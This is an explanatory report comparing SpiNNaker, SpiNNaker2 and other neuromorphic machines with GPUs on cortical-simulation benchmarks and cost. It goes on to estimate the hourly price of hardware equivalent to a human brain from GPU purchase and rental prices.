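*SpiNNaker*, the paper on the chip by Painkras, Plana and colleagues, states that the system can model up to a billion neurons and a trillion synapses in real time, but this was its design capacity. The University of Manchester's *'Human brain' supercomputer with 1 million processors switched on for first time* still described a billion neurons as an eventual aim when the university switched on the millionth core in November 2018.

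The largest network that researchers had run by then had about 77,000 neurons and 0.3 billion synapses, or 0.03% of the planned trillion. Other tests ran more neurons by giving each one fewer connections. One ran 250,000 simple neurons on a single 48-chip board, about a third of the design target for a board.

### A patch of cortex as a benchmark

The 77,000-neuron network is Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann's model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex. It has four layers, each with one group of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons. All the neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with random connections. About half of a neuron's synapses come from within the modelled tissue, and artificial input stands in for the rest of the brain.

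Researchers chose this model because it is about the smallest that can have both a realistic number of synapses per neuron and a realistic chance that any two neurons connect. A larger piece of cortex needs only moderately more synapses per neuron, so a machine that can simulate this model should be able to simulate larger networks with more hardware of the same kind.

Researchers usually measure speed as the number of seconds the machine takes to simulate one second. For energy, they divide the electricity used by the number of synaptic events, each of which is one spike arriving at one synapse. The patch produces nearly a billion of these events per simulated second.

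**SpiNNaker against a conventional cluster.** In *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018) ran the patch on six SpiNNaker boards and on a conventional computer cluster with NEST. Their team included developers of both systems. The two systems produced nearly the same firing rates, irregularity and correlations, and the differences were about as large as those from changing NEST's random numbers.

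The special-purpose SpiNNaker machine ran 20 times slower than real time, while NEST at its fastest ran about three times slower than real time. SpiNNaker used 5.9 microjoules per synaptic event, about the same as the 5.8 NEST used in its most efficient configuration, which ran 4.6 times slower than real time.

The main reason was that the patch is more demanding than the networks the designers planned for. Its synapses act within about half a millisecond, so the simulation needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds instead of 1. Its neurons also have close to 10,000 inputs each instead of 1,000. A core has 200,000 clock cycles per millisecond, and van Albada and colleagues assume that the original design would spend 20,000 of them on neurons and 180,000 on synapses. The shorter steps multiply the work on neurons by ten, and the extra inputs do the same for synapses. Each simulated millisecond then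 takes 2 million cycles, which makes the simulation ten times slower than real time, and overheads doubled that slowdown.

Giving each core fewer neurons would have reduced its workload, but it would also have spread the network over more chips and required more entries than the routing tables could hold. With the software of the time, the minimum was 80 neurons per core.

**Reaching real time.** A year later, Rhodes, Peres and colleagues ran the patch in real time on the same type of chip (*Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*, 2019). They had found that speed depended mostly on how many spikes a core received in each time step, so they redivided the work among groups of five cores. In each group, one core updated 64 neurons, another generated the background input, and three processed incoming spikes. The machine drew about 590 watts, roughly twice as much as before, but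 finished in a twentieth of the time. Energy per synaptic event fell to 0.63 microjoules, or 0.60 in a version with constant background input.

To keep to real time, a core discards any spikes it has not processed by the end of a step. The main version lost 0.76% of synaptic events this way, and the version with constant input lost 2.98%. The firing statistics still matched NEST's, and the machine completed several 12-hour runs. It is unclear whether a network doing a precise task could lose 1% to 3% of its signals without harm.

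Knight and Nowotny simulated the patch on single GPUs in *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions* (2018). A V100 ran about two times slower than real time and used an estimated 0.47 microjoules per synaptic event. They couldn't measure the power of the V100's host computer at the socket, so they combined the GPU's own readings with measurements from another workstation. The Jetson TX2, a small low-power GPU, used 0.30 microjoules per event but ran about 25 times slower than real time.

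By 2019, SpiNNaker was faster than the best published GPU result and used about a third more energy than the V100. Its chips use much older technology, with their smallest features 130 nanometres across, compared with 12 nanometres for the V100.

GPUs were soon faster as well. The table includes several results that *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collected from across the field. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture.

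| System | Year | Seconds per simulated second | Microjoules per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEST, 12 cluster nodes | 2018 | About 3 | 9.9 |
| NEST, 3 cluster nodes | 2018 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 2018 | 20 | 5.9 |
| V100 GPU | 2018 | About 2 | 0.47 |
| Jetson TX2 GPU | 2018 | 25 | 0.30 |
| SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 2019 | 1 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| NEST, one node | 2022 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
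| RTX 4090, a gaming GPU | 2023 | 0.27 | 0.074 |
| neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 2023 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| One FPGA | 2024 | 0.8 | Under 0.021 |

The last row comes from Lindqvist and Podobas's *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024). For SpiNNaker in 2018, the table uses the original paper's 5.9 microjoules, although Senk and colleagues list 4.4. BrainScaleS, a machine from Heidelberg that gives each neuron its own analogue circuit, is not in the table because it can't fit the full patch. It ran a reduced version 10,000 times faster than real time, at 0.012 microjoules per event. *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) reports that no other system had processed more synaptic events per second in a network of this complexity.

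Senk and colleagues still defend SpiNNaker's architecture, arguing that a modern version would beat all the recent processors and GPUs in their comparison if its speed improved with smaller transistors as GPU speeds have. This extrapolates from an old chip, but it suggests SpiNNaker lost its lead mainly because its chips were old.

The GPU results are also limited because each came from a network that fits on one GPU. Rhodes and colleagues doubted that the figures would hold once several GPUs had to exchange data. The macaque vision model that Golosio and colleagues ran supports this doubt. It consists of 32 adapted copies of this patch, and with one copy on each GPU it ran much slower than real time. SpiNNaker's network should cope better as models grow, but Senk and colleagues list no run of the macaque model on SpiNNaker.

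None of these machines comes close to a brain's efficiency. Van Albada and colleagues estimate that the human cortex uses between 19 and 760 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per synaptic event, depending on how often its neurons fire. SpiNNaker uses 0.63 microjoules, which is between 800,000 and 33 million times as much.

### What the machine cost

The University of Manchester put the funding needed to reach a million cores at £15 million (about $20 million), or £260 per chip. The funding covers more than a decade of design and construction, so making another chip to the same design would cost less than £260.

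Fixed costs matter a lot when an order is this small. Furber said in Gazettabyte's *Modelling the Human Brain with specialised CPUs* that the chip team had only five people and went straight to production. Skipping a trial run saved 12% of the cost of building the system.

Rhodes and colleagues simulated the cortical patch on 404 SpiNNaker chips, which come to £105,000 at the project's average cost per chip. A V100 GPU cost around $10,000 and ran the patch at about half the speed. SpiNNaker was therefore more expensive for this simulation, partly because a GPU maker can spread its development costs over far more chips.

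The full machine draws at most 90 kilowatts, according to Furber and colleagues. Later measurements are consistent with this. A fully loaded chip uses about 1 watt, and each of the 1,200 boards uses about 12 watts in addition to the power its chips use, for a total of about 72 kilowatts.

### Scaling up to a human brain

If one machine can simulate a billion neurons, simulating the 86 billion in a human brain would take 86 machines. At £15 million each, they would cost £1.29 billion. They would contain about 5 million chips and draw up to 7.7 megawatts.

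These figures assume that SpiNNaker meets its design target, which is equivalent to about 17,000 neurons per chip. Rhodes and colleagues simulated only 192 neurons per chip in the main version of the patch. Van Albada and colleagues hoped that better software would eventually allow the whole patch to run on half a board using 30 watts, or about 3,200 neurons per chip. The table applies all three densities to 86 billion neurons.

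| Basis | Neurons per chip | Chips | Cost at £15 million per machine | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design target | 17,000 | 5 million | £1.3 billion | 8 MW |
| Hoped-for software | 3,200 | 27 million | £7 billion | 33 MW |
| Measured in 2019 | 192 | 450 million | £117 billion | 660 MW |

The top row describes an easier task than the others because it assumes only 1,000 synapses per neuron, or 8.6×10¹³ in all, which is slightly below the usual range for the brain. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, each core can simulate only a tenth as many neurons, so the cost rises to £13 billion and the power to 77 megawatts. The bottom row is the only one based on a working simulation, but anyone building a machine that needed 450 million chips would improve the software first.

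Even 660 megawatts is much less than the estimated power needs of older conventional machines. *Real-time million-synapse simulation of rat barrel cortex*, a paper on an early SpiNNaker experiment, cites an estimate of about 10 gigawatts for simulating the human cortex in real time on supercomputers like IBM's Blue Gene.

**Simple neurons and fixed synapses.** SpiNNaker's designers optimised it for neurons modelled as single points, without dendrites. The simulated patch also cannot learn, because its synapses are fixed. Van Albada and colleagues report that a simple learning rule cuts the number of neurons per core, and the input each can receive, by a factor of 7, or 2.5 with a better division of work. More elaborate neurons or learning rules would raise the cost.

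A network 86 times larger would need changes to the design, because the four-byte neuron identifiers can distinguish only about 4.3 billion neurons. Distance would also matter, since a packet takes 0.2 milliseconds to pass through 1,000 chips. That delay is acceptable with time steps of one millisecond, but it is twice as long as the steps used to simulate the cortical patch.

Traffic could be a more serious problem. Furber and colleagues calculated that if every neuron has at least one target in the other half of the machine, each link across the middle must handle about 5 million packets per second, close to its capacity of 6 million. A square machine with 86 times as many chips would have only about nine times as many links across the middle, so each would need to handle about 45 million. These figures assume 10 spikes per second. At one spike per second, or with mostly local connections,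 the existing links might be enough.

**Economies of scale.** The £1.3 billion figure includes the cost of research and design 86 times, although all the machines could share one design. A manufacturer making millions of chips would also pay less for each and could use a newer process. *SpiNNaker 2* (2019) describes a plan for SpiNNaker2 to have ten times as many cores for the same power. A realistic price for the top row is therefore probably well below £1.3 billion, if the chips could perform as planned.

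**Useful software.** A brain-sized SpiNNaker would do no useful work until somebody knew how to set its synapses. The cortical patch does not show how to set them. Critics complain that the patch performs no function. Plesser, Davison and colleagues (2025) reply in *Building on models* that its creators intended it as a general model of cortical activity that others could build on. Researchers have since joined two copies of it to study attention.

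The benchmark doesn't depend on individual synaptic weights. Senk and colleagues report that giving every synapse in a group the average weight leaves the measured correlations unchanged. Passing the benchmark therefore doesn't show that a machine could store and use what a worker has learned.

### What researchers have used it for

Researchers have mostly used SpiNNaker to study small parts of the brain in real time. Besides the cortical patch, the University of Manchester's examples include a model of the basal ganglia, a region that Parkinson's disease affects. SpiNNaker has also controlled a robot called SpOmnibot, which interpreted visual input to steer towards certain objects while ignoring others. Running in real time is essential for a robot because it has to respond to its surroundings as they change.

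Loading a model onto the machine was once a serious obstacle. Knight and Nowotny reported in 2018 that preparing and loading the cortical patch took about ten hours, for a simulation that ran for a few minutes. Plesser and colleagues report that the Manchester team later cut the loading time from around eight hours to eight minutes by having the cores generate their own connections in parallel.

Oliver Rhodes, who led the real-time study, described the group's current thinking to Scallan (2026) in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*. He sees two uses for neuromorphic computers, running AI and modelling parts of the brain to understand it better. He says too little is known about the brain for engineers to use it as a simple blueprint. They can still borrow principles such as keeping data close to where the computer uses it and letting processors sleep when no spikes arrive.

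The first SpiNNaker achieves only part of the energy saving expected from letting processors sleep. In the 2019 tests, the 12 boards used 7.11 kilowatt-hours during a 12-hour simulation and 4.93 when idle for the same time, so nearly 70% of the energy did not depend on neurons firing.

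## Neuromorphic machines since SpiNNaker

The first SpiNNaker ran on chips that were already old when it reached full size. TU Dresden and the University of Manchester have since designed a successor, SpiNNaker2, whose smallest features measure 22 nanometres instead of 130. Intel and Zhejiang University have also built machines with a billion or more artificial neurons. If such hardware did a brain's work more cheaply than GPUs, the cost of AI would fall to the level of human wages sooner.

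### What changed on the SpiNNaker2 chip

A SpiNNaker2 chip has 152 cores, compared with 18 on the first version. According to *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, each core has dedicated circuits for exponentials, logarithms and random numbers, which the first machine had to calculate in software. Each core can also multiply matrices of 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. The designers included this because they wanted the chip to run ordinary deep networks, whose computation is mostly matrix multiplication, as well as spiking networks, which hardly need it.

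The router's table holds about 16,000 entries, up from 1,024 in the first machine. Van Albada and colleagues could not spread the cortical patch over more of the first machine's chips because the table had too few entries. Packets can now carry up to 128 bits of data along with the sender's identity, so neurons can send each other numbers as well as spikes.

The designers also addressed the first machine's wasted power when idle. Each core can lower its voltage and clock speed when it has few spikes to process, and the chip's baseline power is under 0.25 watts. A community hardware guide, *SpiNNaker 2*, puts the chip's normal power at about 2 to 5 watts.

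One chip can simulate more than 150,000 neurons and process 1.8 billion synaptic events per second, with time steps of one millisecond. Both figures are roughly ten times the first chip's design targets. They fall well short of the 2019 plan for the new chip, *SpiNNaker 2*, under which one chip would replace a 48-chip board and the full system would have about 50 times the capacity. The tenfold figure somewhat understates the improvement, because the first chip never reached its own target. It simulated at most about 5,200 simple neurons, and the new chip can simulate nearly 30 times as many.

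### The machines in Dresden and Jülich

TU Dresden put the largest SpiNNaker2 machine into operation in April 2025. It has 35,000 chips and over five million cores, according to TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025). eeNews Europe's *World’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons* reports that the machine's makers allow 1,000 neurons per core. That gives about 5 billion neurons, or 6% of the number in a human brain. Vogginger (2025), in *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI*, expected the machine to simulate that many in real time. Like the first machine's figure of one billion neurons, this is a capacity, not the size of a network that anyone has run.

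SpiNNcloud, a company that TU Dresden researchers founded in 2021, sells smaller versions. It changed its name to Sparxity in October 2026, the month it installed a machine called JUBIS at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. JUBIS has 656,640 cores (Peddie, 2026, *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*). It has 90 boards of 48 chips each, or 4,320 chips in total, with room for about 0.66 billion neurons. *Dresden AI chipmaker Sparxity closes Series A, taking funding to $90M* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the system as "worth several million dollars". At 2 to 5 watts each, the chips should draw between 9 and 22 kilowatts in total, not counting cooling and power supplies.

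heise online's *Neuromorphic supercomputer SpiNNaker 2 can be rented in the cloud* gives a speed of up to 0.3 exa-operations (3×10¹⁷) per second for a system of this size. But the chip's designers report a peak of 4.5×10¹² 8-bit operations per second per chip, so 4,320 chips would reach only 1.9×10¹⁶. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest system on offer, which has 16 times as many boards and would reach about 3×10¹⁷.

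Even the lower figure is 19 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, if 8-bit operations are precise enough. By neuron count, the same machine is less than a hundredth of a brain. The amount of this hardware that equals one brain therefore differs more than a thousandfold between the two measures.

If "several million dollars" means three million, JUBIS cost about $700 per chip. A machine for 86 billion neurons would need 570,000 chips and cost about $400 million. Over five years of continuous use, that is about $9,000 an hour before electricity, compared with the $100 hourly wage in Grace's example. Larger orders would presumably lower the price per chip, but simulating a realistic number of synapses per neuron could raise the total considerably.

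### Hala Point, Darwin Monkey and TrueNorth

Intel's Loihi 2 is a research chip for spiking networks. In early 2024, Sandia National Laboratories in the United States received Hala Point, a machine with 1,152 of these chips in a case about the size of a microwave oven. It has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Intel says it uses at most 2,600 watts and can run all its neurons up to 20 times faster than real time.

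Zhejiang University in China presented Darwin Monkey in August 2025. It uses 960 Darwin 3 chips, and the university says it supports over 2 billion neurons and over 100 billion synapses at about 2,000 watts. IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, has a million neurons and 256 million synapses and used about 70 milliwatts in IBM's tests.

The table compares these figures with the brain's. The synapse count for JUBIS assumes 152 million synapses per chip, as given in the hardware guide, and the entry for the first SpiNNaker shows its design target.

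| System | Neurons | Synapses | Power | Watts per billion neurons | Known price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 86 billion | 100 to 1,000 trillion | 20 W | 0.23 | – |
| First SpiNNaker | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 90 kW | 90,000 | £15 million |
| JUBIS (SpiNNaker2) | 0.66 billion | 0.66 trillion | 9 to 22 kW (estimate) | 13,000 to 33,000 | Several million dollars |
| Hala Point (Loihi 2) | 1.15 billion | 0.128 trillion | 2.6 kW | 2,300 | – |
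| Darwin Monkey | 2 billion | 0.1 trillion | 2 kW | 1,000 | – |
| TrueNorth, one chip | 0.001 billion | 0.000256 trillion | 0.07 W | 70 | – |

Per neuron, Darwin Monkey uses about 4,000 times as much power as the brain, Hala Point 10,000 times and JUBIS somewhere between 57,000 and 140,000 times. TrueNorth uses the least, at 300 times, although it is the oldest design of the four.

### Why the neuron counts are not comparable

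TrueNorth's result is a good reason to distrust the column. Its neurons follow a model built into the circuits, with 256 inputs each, and its synapses can take only a few different strengths. SpiNNaker2 runs its neurons as software, so a researcher can program almost any model, but this flexibility takes more power. More complex models also reduce the number of neurons that fit, as was true of the first SpiNNaker according to *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015). A single maximum for such a machine therefore applies only to the simple neurons its makers had in mind.

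The numbers also don't measure what the neurons do. Intel has compared Hala Point to an owl's brain, which it matches in neuron count but not in ability. Some experts consider such comparisons misleading, according to heise online.

Synapses are a better measure of size than neurons, because they take up most of the memory and receive most of the signals. A Loihi 2 chip in Hala Point has about a million neurons and a SpiNNaker2 chip has 152,000, but the SpiNNaker2 chip has room for more synapses, 152 million against 111 million. The Darwin 3 chips in Darwin Monkey hold about 104 million synapses each. These chips have similar numbers of synapses, and their neuron counts differ mostly because some have more synapses per neuron than others.

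Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron and Darwin Monkey about 50, compared with the brain's 1,000 to 10,000. That is why these machines fall further behind when one counts synapses:

| System | Brain's neurons ÷ machine's | Brain's synapses ÷ machine's |
|---|---|---|
| JUBIS | 130 | 150 to 1,500 |
| Hala Point | 75 | 800 to 8,000 |
| Darwin Monkey | 43 | 1,000 to 10,000 |

Hala Point can fit only about 13 million neurons if each has 10,000 synapses. Running faster than real time doesn't get around this limit. A fast machine can simulate different parts of a larger network in turn, but it still has to store all the synapses somewhere.

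The ranking by power also changes. Hala Point and Darwin Monkey both use about 20,000 watts per trillion synapses, which is within the range for JUBIS of 13,000 to 33,000, so SpiNNaker2's apparent disadvantage against its rivals disappears. The brain uses between 0.02 and 0.2 watts per trillion synapses, which makes it at least 65,000 times more efficient than the newer machines by this measure.

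### The case for cheaper computing

The argument for neuromorphic hardware is based on the savings from event-driven computing and keeping memory next to the processors. Gonzalez, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *SpiNNaker2* that AI could benefit from the same principles, especially because moving data has become a bottleneck.

AI models have moved some way in this direction. In a mixture-of-experts model, each piece of text passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In most such models, the experts are large blocks of dense matrix arithmetic, which GPUs handle well. A design called PEER uses millions of tiny experts instead. Xu Owen He, formerly of Google DeepMind and now an adviser to Sparxity, says in Evertiq's *Sparxity closes Series A, bringing total funding to $90 million* (2026) that present hardware limits how far developers can take this approach. Sparxity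 is designing a chip for this approach and aims to run very sparse models up to 44 times faster.

Gonzalez and colleagues also suggest that GPUs may lead partly because of past investment. Dense networks do well on GPUs, so investors pay for better GPUs, which makes dense networks do better still. Sparse methods might have gone further with decades of similar investment. This is plausible and explains why catching up is expensive, but a buyer can't infer from it how good the alternative would have been.

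### What developers have measured

According to Stanciuc, Sparxity says its existing systems run some calculations 10 times faster and use 18 times less energy on selected machine learning tasks. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* reports a best efficiency on deep networks of 2.7 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt. A B300 drawing 1,400 watts peaks at 1.4 trillion or more 16-bit operations per second per watt, and 16-bit operations take more energy than 8-bit ones. By these figures, the SpiNNaker2 chip is at most twice as efficient as a current GPU on dense arithmetic.

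The number of inputs a GPU processes at once can change such comparisons. When Gonzalez and colleagues ran a gesture-recognition network on one SpiNNaker2 chip, it used less energy than an A100, a data-centre GPU, with one input at a time. But larger batches reduce the energy a GPU uses per input, and they don't do this for SpiNNaker2. A robot has to respond to one input at a time, but a company selling access to a language model can usually batch its users' requests.

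In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a larger language model to run on Intel's chip. The model has 370 million parameters (adjustable numbers, such as weights) and avoids ordinary matrix multiplication. In preliminary results, it had up to three times the throughput of conventional language models on an edge GPU (a small GPU for use outside data centres) and used half the energy. Several members of the team work at Intel Labs. The model is tiny by current standards, and an AI company would not use a small GPU to serve a large model.

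In *SymbolicLight V2*, Liu (2026) measured the energy use of an event-driven language model with 194 million parameters on an FPGA. The energy for a complete request fell by 24% to 28%. One reason it fell no further is that 83% of the card's energy went on keeping it loaded and idle, so skipping calculations saved energy largely by finishing the request sooner. The model was also of lower quality than a dense model with the same budget. Liu therefore states that the test doesn't establish better efficiency at equal quality, which is the comparison an employer would need.

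Papers that estimate energy instead of measuring it report much larger savings. They usually count a model's operations and assign less energy to each one in a spiking network, because adding a weight takes less energy than multiplying and adding. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) acknowledges that such estimates leave out hardware details. This omission is serious because moving data often takes more energy than arithmetic.

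Even the estimated savings can shrink as models grow. *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) took several versions of GPT-2 and converted their attention blocks, the parts that relate words to one another, into spiking form. The estimated saving was 85% for the smallest version and 65% for the largest. Larger versions needed more time steps to represent each input in spikes, and each extra step adds computation.

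All these results come from people who designed the chip or the model. *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, a customer, states that the chip's accelerators run AI more efficiently than GPUs, but it adds little because it gives no measurement. Sandia now has both a 24-board SpiNNaker2 system and Hala Point, so it is well placed to measure the chip's efficiency.

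### Why the cost gap probably stays open

Training is the most basic difficulty. Gradient descent needs small changes in the weights to have gradual effects, but in a spiking network a small change usually has no effect on whether a neuron spikes, and occasionally has a large one. The method therefore has to be adapted, and Gonzalez and colleagues demonstrated one adaptation, EventProp, on SpiNNaker2 using a network with a single hidden layer. They also report 91% accuracy at recognising 12 categories of spoken commands with another learning rule, but accept that spiking networks have struggled to match the best conventional ones on standard tests.

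The software is less mature as well. Each SpiNNaker2 core runs a small precompiled program from 128 kilobytes of memory, without an operating system to assign it work. Developers or their tools must divide each network among thousands of these cores. GWDG, the computing centre in Göttingen that offers access to SpiNNaker2, says it still plans to add integration with PyNN, a common programming library for spiking networks. An employer would have to pay for the engineers' time in addition to the chips.

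Production runs are also small, so design costs add a lot to the cost of each chip, as they did for the first SpiNNaker. Sparxity has made just over 70,000 chips across three designs, about an eighth of the number required for one machine with 86 billion neurons.

JUBIS offers little for its price on dense models. Fewer than ten of Nvidia's B300 GPUs match its peak arithmetic speed, and 30 match its 8,640 gigabytes of main memory. The designers' figures for each chip's memory interfaces imply that the whole machine can read about 28 terabytes per second from that memory, which is less than four B300s can read from theirs. Ten B300s cost far less than several million dollars. JUBIS should do better on workloads made up of many small, irregular messages, but few of the AI systems that employers now pay for have such workloads.

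Saving energy would do little to change this, because electricity is a small part of the cost. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, JUBIS's chips use $1 to $2 of electricity an hour, while three million dollars spread over five years comes to $68 an hour. A rival to a B300 that draws 1,400 watts would save only 14 cents an hour if it needed no electricity, plus some cooling and power equipment. Efficiency is worth more where a data centre cannot get a larger power connection, or where a robot has to carry its own battery.

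In *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, Riaz expects neuromorphic chips to work alongside GPUs and take over the jobs where low power matters most, such as cameras and sensors. The measurements so far fit that expectation better than the hope that the chips will provide a cheaper replacement for office workers. Sparxity's plan could still prove Riaz wrong if developers find very sparse models that perform as well as dense ones, and if GPUs' poor performance on those models outweighs Nvidia's advantages in price and software.

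## Converting brain compute into a price per hour

An hour of computing costs more if the machine wears out quickly or spends much of its life idle. The usual formula is:

hourly cost = (purchase price ÷ hours of service life + electricity, cooling and upkeep per hour) ÷ utilisation

Dividing the hourly cost by the machine's peak speed gives p, the price of one FLOP/s for an hour. Multiplying p by an estimate of the brain's compute gives the hourly price of brain-equivalent hardware.

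Nvidia sells a rack of 72 B300-generation GPUs called the GB300 NVL72. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) draws on recent purchase orders that put the rack at just under $5 million. Networking and the other expenses of putting it to work bring the total to $5.68 million. If the rack lasts five years, or 43,800 hours, the calculation is:

$5.68 million ÷ 43,800 hours = $130 an hour for the hardware

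$318,000 a year ÷ 8,760 hours = $36 an hour for a place in a rented data centre

($130 + $36) ÷ 72 GPUs = $2.30 per GPU-hour

That assumes the rack is busy every hour for five years. If it is busy 80% of the time, each useful GPU-hour costs $2.88, and at 60% it costs $3.84. Some data centres bill electricity separately from rent, which would add about 20 cents.

### What to count in the purchase price

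The hourly cost of a chip includes its share of the server around it, which people often leave out when they divide the chip's price by its working hours. In 2025 an H100, Nvidia's previous main data-centre GPU, cost about $26,000, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Over five years that is 59 cents an hour for the chip alone. The consultancy IntuitionLabs gives August 2026 prices of $25,000 to $31,000 for an H100 and $250,000 to $320,000 for a server with eight of them, or $31,000 to $40,000 per GPU. The difference is larger for the GB300. The GPU module reportedly costs $40,000 to $50,000, while its share of the rack is $69,000 and its share of the installed system is $79,000.

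The price per hour also has to cover the building. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $14 billion for things other than computing equipment. The broker Bernstein's estimate, in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), is $35 billion per gigawatt. It assigns $2.5 million of physical infrastructure to each rack of the older GB200 model, on top of $3.4 million of computing hardware. A company that rents space pays for the building through its rent, so adding the construction cost would count it twice.

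The assumed service life of the hardware affects the hourly cost about as much as the purchase price does. AI Impacts spread the cost of brain-equivalent hardware over five years but the cost of existing supercomputers over three. Over three years, it estimated that Japan's K computer cost more than $38,000 an hour. Over five, the figure would be about $24,000. A GPU may still work in its fifth year, but newer chips will have lowered its rental price by then.

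Dividing by service life also leaves out the cost of capital. A company that spends $5 million on a rack must pay interest on the money or give up the return it could have earned elsewhere. Epoch AI allows for this by charging 24% of the price of servers and networking each year, rather than the 20% that dividing by five years gives. Its model of a large American data centre filled with GB200 racks also includes land, staff, taxes and the building, and comes to $8.5 million a year per megawatt. If a GB200 rack draws about as much power as a GB300 rack, that is $1.80 to $1.90 per GPU-hour. The figure from Data Gravity's purchase orders is about a quarter higher, which is unsurprising for small orders of a newer model. Epoch's total would rise by about half if the computing equipment lasted three years, and fall by a little under a fifth if it lasted seven.

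### Three meanings of utilisation

Data Gravity uses "utilisation" to mean the share of hours a GPU is in use. The 71% in Epoch's model is the share of the data centre's power capacity in use. Neither figure measures how fast the chip computes while in use. For a brain-equivalent price, the divisor has to be the share of hours in use multiplied by the share of peak speed that the program achieves. A GPU that is in use 80% of the time and runs at 30% of its peak speed delivers 24% of its specified peak FLOPs, so each FLOP costs about four times as much as the peak figure implies.

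Thirty per cent of peak speed is a reasonable assumption for dense AI work spread over many chips, but high for a simulated brain. The simulation of 86 billion neurons on China's LineShine supercomputer sustained about 1% of peak.

Number formats can cause errors of similar size. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) plots peak speeds for 32-bit numbers and warns that modern AI training usually uses shorter, faster formats. An H100 is about 15 times faster in 16-bit matrix arithmetic than in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Applying the price of a 32-bit FLOP from such a chart to a program that runs well on 16-bit numbers would therefore overestimate the cost about 15-fold.

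Epoch tries to put the formats on one scale by multiplying operations by the number of bits in each. On that scale, the GB300 delivers 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and the GB200 1.76 times. The GB300's lead over the GB200 probably comes from its speed with 4-bit numbers, which would be little help to a program that needs 16 bits. All the 2026 prices below are for 16-bit operations, although Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough for synapses.

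### Why rent is a poor measure of cost

A rental price covers the provider's costs, idle hours and profit, and changes with demand. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives the median advertised price of a B300 in November 2026 as $9.32 an hour, over three times Data Gravity's cost at 80% use. Customers who sign long contracts usually pay much less than the advertised price.

Published rental prices differ even for a single chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October customers of specialist GPU clouds were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53. One of those clouds, Nebius, had just raised its price from $3.85 to $4.50, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

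The table gives chip prices alongside rents for October and November 2026. The MI300X is a GPU from Nvidia's competitor AMD.

| GPU | Purchase price, chip only | Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | Rent per hour | Rent for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $25,000 to $31,000 | 1×10¹⁵ | $2.74 paid, $3.53 advertised | $2.74 to $3.53 |
| MI300X | – | 1.3×10¹⁵ | $2.92 advertised | $2.25 |
| B200 | $30,000 to $50,000 | 2×10¹⁵ | $7.99 advertised | $4.00 |
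| B300 | $40,000 to $50,000 | 2×10¹⁵ | $9.32 advertised | $4.66 |

The speeds of the B200 and B300 are rounded down, which overstates their price per operation by up to a quarter. Even allowing for this, the newest chips are not the cheapest way to rent 16-bit arithmetic. Customers pay extra for the chips' larger memory and their speed with numbers shorter than 16 bits.

GPU rents have risen and fallen, although forecasters often assume that computing prices decline steadily. The H100 index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. But the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.45–$1.95 an hour in October 2025 to $2.10–$2.70 in April 2026, by which time on-demand H100s had sold out. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that GPU rents rose over 2026 while the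 price of using AI models fell. By late November, however, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. The cost of building and running an H100 changed much less than rents did.

### AI Impacts' prices in 2015

In April 2015, years before any of these chips went on sale, Grace at AI Impacts estimated the hourly price of brain-equivalent hardware. She multiplied several estimates of the brain's compute by a price of $10⁻¹³ for one FLOP/s for an hour.

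| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | Price per hour, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3×10¹³ | $3 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 |
| Emulation as a spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 |
| Emulation with ion channels and currents | 10²² | $1 billion |
| Emulation with metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion |

Grace converted Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second into 3×10¹³ FLOP/s, using a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to real computers. The resulting price of $3 per hour was well below most wages, and Grace concluded that if Moravec was right and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution".

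AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware*, published in July 2015, gave a slightly lower price. It put hardware at about $3 per 10⁹ FLOP/s, or $7×10⁻¹⁴ per FLOP/s for each hour of a five-year life. At that price, human-level hardware would cost between $2 an hour and $700 billion an hour.

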